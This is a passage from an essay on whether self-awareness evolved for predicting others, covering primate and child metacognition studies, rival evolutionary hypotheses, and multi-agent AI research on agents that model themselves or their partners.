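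Suppose a woman's companions keep telling her that she is bad-tempered before meals. She learns something about herself that she might never have noticed, and she can then expect the same of others. This reverses Humphrey's order, because she learns how hunger affects her from people who have watched her.

If Edwardes is right, self-awareness can't have helped monkeys compete for fruit, because monkeys don't tell each other what they think of one another. But his account fits some parts of self-awareness better than others. People may well need others to teach them that they are generous or vain, and perhaps even to give them a concept of themselves as one person among many, but it is less clear that they need others in order to notice that they are thirsty.

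Dix thinks a simple sense of self came before language. He cites Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was 18 months old and had only about 60 signs until she was seven. She later wrote that she knew then that her kicks hurt her nurse, and that after a tantrum she felt something "akin to regret". Dix allows that the adult Keller may have read some of this back into her childhood.

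### The same order for sentience

Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The Social Origins of Consciousness*, also start with relations to others, but they use them to explain sentience. They propose that pleasant and unpleasant feelings first evolved because they helped animals stay with their group. They think self-awareness came much later and has functions of its own, which they don't try to explain.

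In Andrews and Miller's account, animals lived in groups before the Cambrian explosion, the burst of animal evolution about 530 million years ago. They moved slowly or not at all and responded directly to their surroundings, so staying together was easy. Then muscles made animals faster, and nervous systems let them learn, remember and delay their responses. Each animal became harder for the others to predict, just as new predators made it more dangerous to be alone. Animals that felt bad when separated from the group, and good when close to it, paid more attention to their companions and learned to predict them. Andrews and Miller write that consciousness "only later (possibly much later) was turned inwards toward the self".

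They support this with experiments in which animals give up other things for company. Trout, for example, will tolerate increasingly strong electric shocks to stay near another trout, although goldfish won't. Such experiments show that company matters a great deal to many animals today, but not that feelings first evolved for its sake, since an animal that already felt pain and hunger could have come to value company later. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't explain why any animal became aware of its own feelings.

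### From others to oneself and back again

Pivovarov (2026), in *TEVSER*, combines the two orders. His theory describes a series of levels at which animals represent more and more about themselves and their surroundings. At one level, an animal living in a group begins to represent its companions as having inner states. At the next, it becomes aware of itself as one individual among others, because the way its companions address, judge and respond to it draws its attention to itself. Pivovarov then suggests that the animal may use this self-knowledge as a template for predicting others, and cites research on social projection.

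In this theory, self-awareness arises from social life and then improves it. Pivovarov places its beginnings in primates, perhaps between 23 and 3 million years ago, but calls such dates illustrative. He puts the level before it much earlier and mentions fish that swam in shoals. That seems to credit fish with too much, because they can stay together by following simple rules about their neighbours' movements, without representing anyone's inner states.

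### One model with two uses

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory doesn't require either ability to come first. It builds on the idea of the body schema, the brain's simplified model of where the limbs are and how they move, which helps it control movement. Graziano proposes that the brain also has a simplified model of its own attention, the process by which it devotes more resources to some signals than to others. This model represents attention as a kind of mental grasp of an object and leaves out the neurons and electrical signals. Graziano thinks this is why people believe they have an inner awareness.

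A monkey could use the model to keep its own attention on the fruit when something else moves nearby. It could also use the model to represent a rival's attention, and expect the rival to reach for whatever it is attending to. Some evidence supports the first use. People can direct attention to something they aren't aware of seeing, but that attention is less stable and adapts less well.

Graziano's theory covers only part of what Humphrey needs. An animal that knows a rival is attending to the fruit can better predict what the rival will do next, but it still doesn't know whether the rival is hungry enough to fight.

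### What each order predicts

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, set out what several of these accounts predict. Carruthers is one of the authors. They also include a fourth possibility, defended by Nichols and Stich, that the brain has separate systems for knowing oneself and knowing others. Their predictions, with the order of evolution added, look roughly like this:

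| Account | Which ability could an animal have alone? | What if mindreading is impaired? | What if you have to read someone's mind while judging your own confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self first | Knowing itself | Self-knowledge can stay intact | Confidence judgements may get worse |
| Others first | Knowing others | Self-knowledge suffers | Confidence judgements get worse |
| One mechanism for both | Neither | Self-knowledge suffers | Confidence judgements get worse |
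| Separate systems | Either | Self-knowledge can stay intact | No particular reason for them to get worse |

Only the question about animals separates all four accounts. The others mainly test whether the two abilities depend on each other.

### Monkeys that decline a test

The best evidence that knowing oneself came first is from macaques. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, often let them choose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing, while a monkey that declined the test always got a less appealing pellet. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, so they seem to have declined when they had forgotten the picture.

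In a later version, Nate Kornell and his colleagues gave macaques tasks such as picking the longest of several lines, then had them bet on whether they had been right. The monkeys bet by choosing one of two symbols, one for a large win or loss and the other for a small win or loss. They tended to bet more after correct answers. If macaques can judge their own knowledge but not anyone else's, then knowing oneself can exist without knowing others, as the self-first account predicts.

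The second half of that claim is doubtful, because the rhesus monkeys that stole grapes from people who couldn't see them may have understood more about others than researchers once thought.

Nicholson and colleagues question the first half. An easy choice feels good, and people who feel good take more risks, so a monkey may find the large bet more attractive after an easy choice than after a hard one. It would then bet sensibly without representing its own uncertainty. A similar explanation could apply to Hampton's experiment if a faint memory makes taking the test less appealing.

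### Autistic children and the same bets

Nicholson and colleagues tested this explanation with people. Autistic people tend to find it harder to understand others' minds, so the researchers asked whether autistic people also have trouble judging their own. They compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 non-autistic peers of similar age and IQ.

On each of 60 trials, participants saw two patches on a screen and chose the lighter or the more densely dotted one. They then bet, like the monkeys, by clicking one of two shapes. One shape won or lost 30 points and the other 10. In a second set of 60 trials, the points worked the same way, but participants answered the question "Are you confident?" with yes or no.

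The researchers calculated how well the bets or answers separated right choices from wrong ones. A higher score is better:

| | Autistic group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Bets | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Confidence question | 0.88 | 1.36 |

They then adjusted these scores for how well each person could tell the patches apart. The autistic group did significantly worse on the confidence question, but not on the bets. Performance on one task was also unrelated to performance on the other, although the two tasks look almost identical.

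This counts against using the monkeys' bets as evidence of self-knowledge. If people can bet well without drawing on whatever they use to judge their confidence, monkeys may be able to as well, though they might solve the task differently than people do.

The evidence that autistic children know their own minds less well is weaker. The difference in the gap between the groups across the two tasks was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). Across participants, accuracy on the confidence question was only weakly related to skill at describing the intentions of animated triangles (a correlation of 0.24), and almost unrelated to skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The confidence question may also have been harder for the autistic group because it was the only one that asked about a mental state in words.

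An earlier study by the same research group, *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019), found a different result in adults. Adults with an autism diagnosis judged their own accuracy as well as other adults did, but took longer. Among students and in the general population, people with more autistic traits were worse at judging their own accuracy. Autistic adults may have learned to compensate, which would fit with their slower answers. But their intact accuracy also fits the prediction of Goldman, who thinks self-knowledge comes first.

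Even a clear deficit in autistic people's knowledge of their own minds wouldn't settle which ability came first. Goldman expected autistic people to know their own minds because he thought their difficulty lay in imagining other people's situations. But another theorist who thinks self-knowledge came first could say that autistic people have trouble understanding others because they have trouble understanding themselves. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test this explanation.

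### Reading two minds at once

Their second experiment interfered with mindreading in people who don't normally have trouble with it. They gave 160 students either the bets or the confidence question, now for real money. Half the students also listened to actors speaking short phrases and had to say which of two words described the speaker's state of mind. For "That's not what I was told", they chose between "uneasy" and "provoked".

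Listening to the actors made the students worse at judging their own confidence. Their average score, before adjustment, fell from 1.76 to 1.13. The scores for bets fell only slightly, from 1.38 to 1.33. A third experiment added other secondary tasks to check that ordinary distraction wasn't responsible. The researchers concluded that judging one's own confidence draws on the same resources as reading other minds.

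This is better evidence than the autism result, because the researchers created the difficulty themselves. The finding is hard to explain if the two abilities are completely separate, but it fits the other three accounts. If people understand a speaker by first consulting their own states, as Goldman thinks, then listening to the actors would compete with self-knowledge too. The experiment shows that adults use something in common for both tasks, but it doesn't show which task that shared ability originally evolved for.

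### Brains and children

Brain imaging has the same limitation. Graziano and his colleagues found that the brain networks people use to attribute awareness to themselves and to others converge on the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back and side of the brain. Faraji and Metz (2023), in *Toward reframing brain-social dynamics*, note that the right temporoparietal junction is involved both in redirecting attention and in social thinking, so the overlap might come from something as general as shifting attention. *The difference between metacognition and mindreading* suggests that knowing oneself and knowing others may differ mainly in whose mental states are monitored, so some overlap is likely on almost any account.

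Researchers disagree about whether children understand other people's minds before their own. According to *Our Own Minds* (2010), young children mainly interpret other people's minds, and interpret their own only in later childhood. The book attributes this to their need to work out how and why adults do things. Dix reports that children begin to understand and talk about their own mental states at about the same age as other people's. He takes this to be consistent with knowing others having come first, although it fits a shared mechanism for both at least as well.

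Faraji and Metz summarise the others-first view as "'you' is older than 'I'". They cite experiments in which infants of six and ten months preferred a character who had helped another to one who had hindered it. A large replication by the ManyBabies consortium has since failed to find that preference. Even if the preference were reliable, an infant could like a helper without understanding much about what the helper thinks or wants. And 12-month-olds used their own experience of a blindfold to judge what an adult could see, which suggests that infants learn about others from their own experience very early.

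Carruthers thinks studying children's development can't settle which came first. One reason to agree is that abilities need not appear in children in the order they evolved. If animals first used mindreading on others and only later on themselves, a child who inherits the complete system could still start using it on others and on themselves at the same time.

### What the argument loses if others came first

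No result so far clearly favours one order. The opt-out tests no longer strongly support the view that self-knowledge came first, and the experiments on people suggest that knowing oneself and knowing others share a mechanism but don't show how it originated. Carruthers argues that the evidence doesn't bear out the evolutionary predictions of accounts that include introspection, but researchers also have no clear case of an animal that understands other minds and not its own.

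If knowing others came first, the evolutionary argument would no longer explain how mindreading began. Humphrey's introspectionists beat the behaviour-readers because looking inward gave them the idea of hunger. An animal that attributed hunger to its rivals before recognising its own must have got the idea some other way. Selection would have favoured the ability to attribute hunger to others, and self-awareness could have been a by-product.

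Self-awareness could still have become useful later. Everett thinks introspection makes people more empathetic because it lets them perceive their own feelings, desires and intentions more clearly than anyone else can. How much self-awareness would help an animal depends on what the animal can already do.

Suppose a monkey judges its rivals' hunger from how long they have gone without food. One rival in ten has recently been ill, which changes its appetite, so the monkey can only guess about those. It judges 80% of the others correctly, which makes its overall accuracy about 77%. The monkey then falls ill, notices how its own appetite changes, and afterwards judges recently ill rivals as well as it judges the others. Its overall accuracy rises to 80%.

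In the earlier example of monkeys competing for a fruit worth 10 units, a monkey with 80% accuracy gained 3 units per encounter. If reading its rivals alone gave it 77% accuracy, it would gain 2.7 units, and knowing itself would add only 0.3. But an animal that can already represent hunger in others may need little extra machinery to represent its own, so even a small gain could be enough for selection to preserve and improve self-awareness. In that case, self-awareness would have begun as a by-product and become an adaptation for predicting others, much as feathers became adapted for flight.

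The argument would be weakened less if a single mechanism had been used to know both oneself and others from the start. Getting better at predicting rivals would then have directly improved self-awareness. But other uses of the mechanism, such as controlling one's own attention, would have improved self-awareness too, so it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from competition with others.

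## What else could self-consciousness have evolved for?

A mechanism that helps an animal control its own attention could spread even if it didn't help the animal predict rivals. Researchers have also proposed that self-consciousness evolved for climbing, planning, making decisions in groups or maintaining a reputation. These proposals concern different kinds of self-knowledge, so more than one could be right.

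### Climbing with a heavy body

In 1995 the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and the anthropologist John Cant proposed that great apes became self-aware because their ancestors were too heavy to climb without thinking. Wright's *The Tarzan Syndrome* describes how this "clambering hypothesis" grew out of watching orangutans in Sumatra. A monkey can jump onto the end of a branch and hang on when the branch bends. A male orangutan can weigh more than 80 kg, and a fall may kill it. It climbs slowly, perhaps holding a vine with one hand and a branch with the other while bracing a foot against a trunk.

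The argument goes like this:

1. The common ancestor of the great apes probably lived in trees and weighed at least three times as much as the heaviest tree-dwelling monkey.
2. Routine movements that are safe for a monkey often failed this ancestor.
3. To do better next time, it had to work out that its own weight had broken the branch, so it began to represent itself as a cause of events.
4. Its descendants could then add to this simple idea of themselves.

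Povinelli took the third step from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that young children become conscious of their actions and intentions when those actions fail.

The hypothesis would explain why fairly solitary orangutans recognise themselves in mirrors and sociable macaques don't. But de Waal doubts that orangutans climb in a more complex or deliberate way than some spider monkeys do.

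Povinelli also thought that chimpanzees understand themselves but not others, which would mean that self-awareness didn't evolve for mindreading. In one of his experiments, chimpanzees begged from a person with a bucket over his head as often as from one with a bucket on his shoulder. In later experiments, however, chimpanzees took account of what a rival had seen, which weakens this part of his case.

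Wild orangutans seem to use knowledge of their own weight. Chappell, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *The Ontogeny of gap crossing behaviour in Bornean Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus wurmbii)*, recorded more than 8,600 crossings between trees by 12 orangutans. To cross the widest gaps, the animals bent trunks and vines with their weight, sometimes rocking back and forth until they could reach the next tree. An adult male can weigh ten times as much as an infant, so an orangutan has to keep adjusting its technique as it grows. But these techniques were most common at four or five years old, when the animals were still light. Chappell and colleagues think they were probably practising through play.

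Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, tested whether apes that understand their own weight also recognise themselves. They gave 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas small mirrors, and later a food box with a lid on top. When the box was on a pole, an ape had to climb onto the box, then step off the lid to open it. Both species succeeded on more than 96% of their attempts. Only two chimpanzees clearly used a mirror to examine themselves, and apes that examined themselves more were not significantly better at opening the box.

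Because so few apes passed one test and nearly all passed the other, the researchers could easily have missed a connection between the two. The apes had also practised with the box on the ground, and they could feel the lid move under them. But elephants, which don't climb trees, have solved a similar task in which their own weight was the obstacle, so climbing can't be the only reason to understand one's own weight.

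If the clambering hypothesis is right, self-awareness should depend on an animal's weight and way of moving, regardless of how many rivals it has. The animal should also understand its own body before it understands its own wants. An orangutan can know it is too heavy for a branch without knowing that it is hungry, so the hypothesis leaves unexplained much of what Humphrey wanted to explain.

### Planning for a need you don't have yet

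In *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind*, Suddendorf and Corballis argue that only humans can relive events from their past and imagine events in their future. They think this ability depends partly on self-awareness and on being able to separate an imagined state of mind from one's present one.

Suppose a monkey has eaten its fill and is about to spend the night far from any food. Carrying fruit along takes effort, so the monkey has a reason to do it only if it can foresee being hungry in the morning. A well-fed monkey also has to imagine hunger it doesn't feel when it tries to predict a hungry rival. An ability that evolved for planning could therefore have become useful for mindreading later, or the other way round.

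According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can anticipate a need they don't currently have. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and their colleagues challenged it with an experiment on scrub jays. The birds learned that they would get breakfast in one compartment but not in another. When they unexpectedly had the chance to store food in the evening, they put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. They may have been planning for a hungry morning, or may simply have associated that compartment with hunger.

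There is also evidence that animals remember past events. Fitch and colleagues describe work by Jonathan Crystal, who argues that rats remember what happened, where and when, and can replay the order of events. He infers that rats experience the past subjectively. But a rat could remember an event without thinking of it as something that happened to itself.

Brain injury can impair planning without impairing mindreading, at least in adults. Also in 2007, R. Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues reported on two people with brain injuries who could no longer recall events from their own lives but did as well as other people on tests of theory of mind. Both had learned about other minds before their injuries, so the result doesn't show that a child could do so without such memories.

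If self-awareness evolved for planning, it should be most useful where food is sometimes plentiful and sometimes scarce, even to an animal with no rivals. If it evolved for mindreading, it should be useful wherever animals compete for food, even if food is available all year. Storing food by instinct wouldn't be much evidence of planning, so a fair test would have to give animals a problem their ancestors never faced.

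### Telling others how sure you are

Self-knowledge might also have evolved because people could share it. In 2012 the psychologist Chris Frith proposed that explicit metacognition, the kind people can reflect on and talk about, evolved because it improves group decisions. Nicholas Shea, Frith and others developed the idea in 2014. They argued that although a brain can take account of its own uncertainty unconsciously, people can also think and say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful" because this makes the information available to others working on the same task.

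Suppose two hunters must agree on which of two valleys has game. Each finds clear tracks on half of all days and is then right 90% of the time. On other days each is right 60% of the time, so each alone averages 75%. Their findings are independent. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, they are still right 75% of the time. If they follow whoever is surer, and toss a coin only when they are equally sure, they are right 82.5% of the time. But if one of them always claims to be sure, their accuracy falls to about 79%.

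Bahador Bahrami, Frith and colleagues tested this with real pairs in 2010. Both members saw two displays and said which contained a faint target, then talked it over if they disagreed. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than the better member did alone. In the researchers' model, people share how confident they feel, and the pair's sensitivity is the sum of the two members' sensitivities divided by √2. Two equally good observers should therefore be about 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. If one is less than about 0.41 times as sensitive as the other, the pair should do worse than the better member alone.

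Frith extends the argument to reasons. People often don't know why they did something, but explaining themselves to others can give them a more accurate picture. A hunter can't check how sure his companion feels, but if she says she saw fresh tracks, he can go and look.

Nicholson and colleagues found that reading other minds interfered with students' reports of confidence but hardly affected their bets, which fits Shea and Frith's distinction. People may therefore have one kind of confidence that guides their own behaviour and another that they can report. But the result could also arise because people judge their own confidence by mindreading, so it doesn't show that the second kind evolved for reporting.

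These experiments show that sharing confidence is useful today. If the ability evolved for this purpose, it should be most developed in species that cooperate and can tell each other how sure they are. A monkey has no reason to tell its rival that it is unsure whether to fight. Humphrey's introspectionist, by contrast, benefits from self-knowledge without sharing it. Frith thinks explicit metacognition is uniquely human, so his proposal can't explain any self-awareness in apes, but it could explain why people can say so much more than apes about their own minds.

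### Managing goals and reputation

In *Evolution of the Symbolic Self*, Sedikides and Skowronski propose a function for the "symbolic self", the self that people can put into words. This self stores what a person knows about herself, including her goals and how she thinks others see her. It also guides her actions and lets her change her goals when her circumstances change.

Sedikides and Skowronski suggest that self-consciousness became useful when human ancestors moved from forests to the savanna, where food was more scattered and hunting required planning. A man who knew that he was a slow runner but a patient tracker could choose his hunting route accordingly. He could also present this picture of himself to others and expect them to accept it. He could tell from his feelings of pride or shame whether he was meeting his goals.

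Their proposal includes social uses, so it overlaps with the mindreading argument. But they think people want to protect and improve their self-image as well as know the truth about themselves. Someone who overestimates her own courage may make a better impression, but she will also expect others to be braver than they are and so misjudge her rivals. Self-knowledge should therefore be accurate if it evolved mainly for predicting others, but flattering if it evolved mainly for reputation. People tend to rate themselves above average on many desirable traits. That supports the reputation account for traits such as generosity, but not for hunger, which people usually have little reason to exaggerate.

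Sedikides and Skowronski date the symbolic self to between 30,000 and 60,000 years ago, when burials, personal ornaments and art suggest that people thought about who they were. Other researchers link it to farming about 10,000 years ago, or to religion and philosophy less than 3,000 years ago. Sedikides and Skowronski admit that their choice of date partly reflects personal preference and that the evidence is "weak or even contradictory".

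Skowronski and Sedikides (2017) are more confident in *On the Evolution of the Human Self*. They now count several other kinds of self-knowledge, such as memories of events and a sense of causing one's own actions, and think that parts of the human self are more than 100,000 years old. As evidence that the self is useful, they cite people with schizophrenia or autism, who may have a weaker sense of self and don't function as well. But these conditions affect people in many other ways, so a weaker sense of self may not be the cause of their difficulties.

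### Coping with others' suffering

In *Proposal for an evolutionary approach to self-consciousness*, Menant (2014) suggests that self-consciousness began when human ancestors identified with one another. They already represented their companions as individuals in the world, and came to represent themselves in the same way. But identifying with companions who were hurt or in danger made them much more anxious. Some stopped identifying with others, and their descendants became today's apes. Others learned to manage the anxiety by protecting and comforting each other, cooperating and eventually using language, all of which drove further mental evolution.

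Menant thinks these benefits came from managing the anxiety, not from self-consciousness itself. If he is right, people's self-awareness should be more closely tied to distress at others' suffering than to skill at outwitting them. The toddlers who recognised themselves and comforted a playmate fit this prediction, but they also fit Gallup's account. Menant also assumes that modern apes are not self-conscious, which is hard to reconcile with chimpanzees' behaviour in front of mirrors. He gives no direct evidence that anxiety drove these changes.

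### The objection from solitary animals

Social explanations seem to imply that solitary animals have no use for consciousness. Rahimian (2021), in *Consciousness in Solitude*, makes this objection to a theory by Axel Cleeremans and colleagues, in which consciousness requires a rich social environment. Rahimian argues that a model of the self could evolve because it helps an animal control its behaviour, and a model of attention because it helps the animal control its attention. If the animal's descendants later lived in groups, they could use the same models to understand others.

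This objection is mainly about sentience. An octopus that lives alone and feels pain would be a problem for Cleeremans's theory, but not for an argument about why animals became aware of their own wants. Rahimian's alternative applies to part of self-consciousness, because an animal might control its behaviour better if it kept track of its own states. But it doesn't explain why a solitary animal would think of itself as one individual among others.

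Even a self-aware solitary animal wouldn't necessarily count against the mindreading argument. Solitary animals still meet rivals and mates, and know little about them. In the berry calculation, one's own choice was most informative to someone who had seen nobody else choose. Suppose a monkey already knows its companions well, so self-knowledge gains it only 0.1 units of energy in each of 100 encounters a year. A bear that meets only five others a year, but gains 2 units each time, would benefit just as much.

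### Could it have no function?

Some philosophers think consciousness has no effect on behaviour. Jerry Fodor wrote that, as far as anybody knows, whatever our conscious minds do, "they could do just as well if they weren't conscious". Critics usually reply that natural selection can't favour something that has no effects. That is true, but consciousness could have no effects and still exist as a by-product. Skowronski and Sedikides compare this possibility to men's nipples, which exist because they are part of the basic mammalian body plan. A sense of self might likewise emerge from any brain with enough neurons connected in the right way.

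William James offered a better reply in 1890. If feelings had no effects, it would be a remarkable coincidence that burns hurt and food is pleasant when we are hungry. Fitch and colleagues add that people whose consciousness is disturbed often behave in ways that harm them. This is weaker evidence, since whatever disturbs their consciousness may also disturb unconscious processes.

It is harder to argue that self-consciousness does nothing than that experience in general does nothing, at least if self-consciousness includes using information about one's own states. Even if self-awareness only comments on decisions after the brain has made them, as with the patient who invented a reason for getting up, it could matter to a person's reputation, because a false explanation also affects what other people think.

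In *Why Are We Conscious?*, Bidner and Francois (2025) use a similar idea to propose a function for experience. In their model, experience doesn't affect the decisions it accompanies, but people can describe it to attract partners. People who cooperate have different inner lives from people who exploit their partners. An exploiter can pretend to have a cooperator's inner life, but must first learn what it is like, which is harder when that inner life is richer.

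Suppose an exploiter gets 4 units from a cooperative partner and 1 from another exploiter. Pretending to be a cooperator is worthwhile if it secures a cooperative partner and uses up less than 3 units. A cooperator with a richer inner life is harder to imitate and so more likely to end up with another cooperator. Bidner and Francois find that consciousness evolves only in some situations of this kind, and only if pretending uses up neither too few nor too many units.

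The model shows that experience could evolve without affecting the behaviour it accompanies, but it assumes that people can report their experiences, which already takes some self-awareness. It also works only if pretending is hard, and an exploiter who has spent years listening to cooperators might find it easy.

### Different functions at different times

Self-consciousness could have had several of these functions in turn. Apes might first have represented their own weight, then used knowledge of their own wants to predict rivals, and humans might later have put that knowledge into words. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (Newen and Montemayor, 2025) distinguishes self-consciousness from basic arousal and general alertness. According to AlphaGalileo's *Why Do We Have a Consciousness?*, Newen thinks simple forms of self-consciousness developed in parallel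 with the other two. Its core function, in this view, is to help us fit into society and coordinate with others. But if its simple forms are as old as arousal and alertness, they may first have had other uses.

This flexibility may make the mindreading argument untestable. Suppose that if the argument is right, there is a 90% chance that a species whose members rarely need to predict each other will be unaware of its own wants, and that if rival accounts are right, the chance is 50%. Finding that the species is unaware would then favour the argument by 1.8 to 1, while finding that it is aware would count against the argument by 5 to 1. But if supporters can always say that awareness evolved for something else in that species, they should also put the chance at 50%, and neither result would favour either side.

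One solution is to specify which kind of self-knowledge the argument explains. Mikhalevich says that how to divide consciousness into traits is a problem in its own right, because one part could be an adaptation and another its by-product. The mindreading argument is most plausible for awareness of one's own wants and fears. If it is limited to that awareness, it could be right even if orangutans know their own weight because they climb. It would be weakened if animals' awareness of their own hunger never helped them predict what rivals would do.

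Biologists look for signs of what a feather evolved for in its structure. Down keeps a bird warm, while flight feathers are asymmetrical and curved in ways that help a wing generate lift. Self-knowledge might show similar signs. If it evolved for predicting rivals, an animal should be able to use what it knows about its own hunger to predict a rival's behavior, even when the two aren't equally hungry. If it evolved for planning, the animal might anticipate its own hunger well but fail to understand another animal's.

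## Do artificial agents gain from modelling themselves?

Researchers can compare artificial agents built with a model of themselves to agents built without one. This approximates an experiment that nobody can run on a monkey: removing its awareness of its own hunger to see whether it then gets less fruit.

The evolutionary argument doesn't automatically apply to machines. It is strongest for an animal that competes for scarce resources against rivals built like itself, when it can't see what they want and can't easily predict it without using itself as a model. Whether an artificial agent is in that situation depends largely on its designers.

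### Would a machine need a self-model?

Artificial agents can compete for limited resources, as when two programs need the same processor. Many learn by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. If the reward depends on beating a rival, training will favour better prediction, much as natural selection might.

Designers can also reward agents for helping. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents that predict how another agent will respond, then weight the other's payoff by λ and their own by 1 − λ. Suppose an agent can take a whole fruit, worth 10 units, or share it so that each gets 6. With λ = 0 it takes the fruit. With λ = 0.5 it shares, because taking scores 5 and sharing scores 6. The agent uses the same ability to predict in both cases, so predicting others well doesn't have to lead to competition.

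When one company runs two artificial agents, a programmer can let each read the other's goal. A programmer can also give an agent a separate predictor of other agents. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes MARLKIT, a toolkit for building groups of learning agents, in which models of other agents are an optional part. That part can hold one model for each agent or predict what the whole group will do, and neither approach has to draw on the predicting agent's own mind. Some agents may learn to model others without a separate predictor, as *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports for networks with a simple kind of memory.

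### Copies and strangers

Machines can meet exact copies of themselves, which gives them a big advantage over monkeys in predicting others. In the berry calculation, you could predict a stranger's choice from your own 67% of the time. If the other agent is a copy of you in the same situation, and neither of you chooses at random, this prediction is always right. If half of the agents you meet are copies, and the rest agree with you no more often than chance, it is right 75% of the time. If none are copies, it is right 50% of the time.

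Many programs choose partly at random. Suppose you and your copy each pick red berries 80% of the time. If you predict that your copy will do whatever you have just done, you will be right only 68% of the time, because one of you will sometimes pick black when the other doesn't. If you know your own odds, you can predict red every time and be right 80% of the time. Knowing its own disposition can therefore help a program predict its copy better than knowing its last choice, and a program can sometimes read such odds directly from its own network.

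*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives another reason for an agent to model itself. Other agents form beliefs about what it will do, so it can't predict them accurately without also modelling itself. The paper describes idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, and proves that they can reach consistent predictions of each other. But these agents weigh every possible explanation in a way that no real computer can carry out exactly.

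Projection is riskier when the other agent is a different kind of system. Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes that an AI system should work out what people want by looking for what it has in common with them. He explicitly assumes that other individuals' rewards and ways of acting resemble the system's own. A robot that never gets tired would have little basis for judging whether a person wants to stop work.

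### "What would I want if I had done that?"

The best-known attempt to build Humphrey's idea into a machine, though without citing him, is now an early one. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that infer another player's goal by running their own policy, the network that chooses their moves. The network takes three inputs: the state of the game, the player's own goal, and a guess at the other player's goal. It works like this:

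1. The agent starts by treating every goal as equally likely for the other player.
2. It chooses its own move, using its own goal and its best guess at the other's.
3. It watches the other player move.
4. It runs the same network from the other player's position, putting its guess in the place where its own goal usually goes. This gives the odds of each move if it were the other player and had that goal.
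5. It leaves the network alone and adjusts the guess, usually ten times, to make the move it has just seen more likely.
6. When the game ends, it updates the network itself according to the reward.

In the fourth step, the agent also enters its own true goal as the other player's guess about that goal. It therefore assumes that the other player has already worked out what it wants, the kind of egocentric error that simulation theorists expect people to make.

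In one of the three test games, two agents competed for scarce resources. They moved around a grid containing two each of four items, and each tried to collect the ingredients of its own secret recipe. One might need two suns and a star while the other needed two stars and a moon. There were only two stars, so only one agent could finish. The self-based agents won about 75–80% of their games, and their opponents won 15–20%, whether those opponents had no model of the other player or had learned to predict its moves. But an agent that was told the other's recipe easily beat the self-based agents.

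In a cooperative game, each agent had a secret colour. Both earned more for collecting coins of either agent's colour and lost points for coins of a third colour. The self-based agents collected more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Two other kinds of agent could predict their partner's moves about half the time but collected both colours equally often, apparently because they never worked out their partner's goal.

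This is good evidence for tracking hidden states, the third step of the evolutionary argument, but weaker evidence for using oneself as the model. The self-based agents differed from their opponents both in using their own policy and in inferring an explicit goal. No opponent inferred goals using a model learned from watching others, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the self-model.

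Raileanu and colleagues' agents avoid the mistake of the well-fed monkey that expects a hungry rival to leave the fruit, because the goal is a separate input that they can change while keeping everything else the same. But their designers gave them this input and a list of possible goals, so the agents didn't discover by introspection that they had goals. In this respect they are rather like an animal born with the concept of hunger.

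In the third game, one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through to its goal. The method worked only after each agent had learned both roles, and its lead over the alternatives was smaller. An agent that had only walked through doors would have had no policy of its own for standing on switches. The method assumes that the other player is just like oneself, and Raileanu and colleagues list departures from this assumption as a problem for future work.

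### Predicting others without a self

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a network, ToMnet, that predicts what other agents will do without any model of itself. One part summarises an agent's character from its past behaviour, another summarises its current state of mind from what it has done so far in the present game, and a third uses both to predict its next move. ToMnet never plays the games, and it doesn't need to be capable of the behaviour it predicts.

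The first experiment shows how the observer learns. The researchers created several "species" of simple agents. Each agent chose among five actions with its own fixed odds. In a predictable species, one agent might nearly always go left and another nearly always up. In an erratic species, each agent spread its choices more evenly. The observer watched 1,000 agents of one species, then had to predict what new ones would do.

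If an agent with five possible actions has gone left *k* times out of *n*, an ideal observer puts the chance that it will go left next at (*k* + α)/(*n* + 5α), where α is small for predictable species and large for erratic ones. With two actions and α = 1, this is Dawes's rule for the berries. In the most predictable species α was 0.01, so seeing an agent go left once raises the chance from 20% to 96%. In the most erratic species α was 3, and the chance rises only to 25%. ToMnet's predictions came close to the ideal observer's. Unlike the students who ignored the first chip from the urn, it had learned how much to infer from a single observation.

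ToMnet did worse when it had trained on one species of agent and then observed another, so expectations can mislead whether they come from oneself or from watching the wrong population. An agent that only projects from itself can draw on just one species, but ToMnet, after training on a mixture, learned to work out which kind it was observing.

In later experiments, ToMnet learned to infer other agents' goals and passed a version of a classic false-belief test. So a self-model isn't necessary for understanding others, at least for a machine that can first observe a thousand of them. An agent that models others on itself draws on what it learned by playing, which should help most when it has seen few other agents.

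### Learning to explain your own behaviour first

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Humphrey's introspectionist, who learns how hunger works in himself and then applies this to his neighbours. Each agent practises inferring the goal and beliefs behind a series of its own actions. It can check its answers because it knows what its goal and beliefs actually were. It then checks whether it would take the same actions if it had the goal and beliefs it inferred. After this, it uses the same method to explain other agents' actions, without further training.

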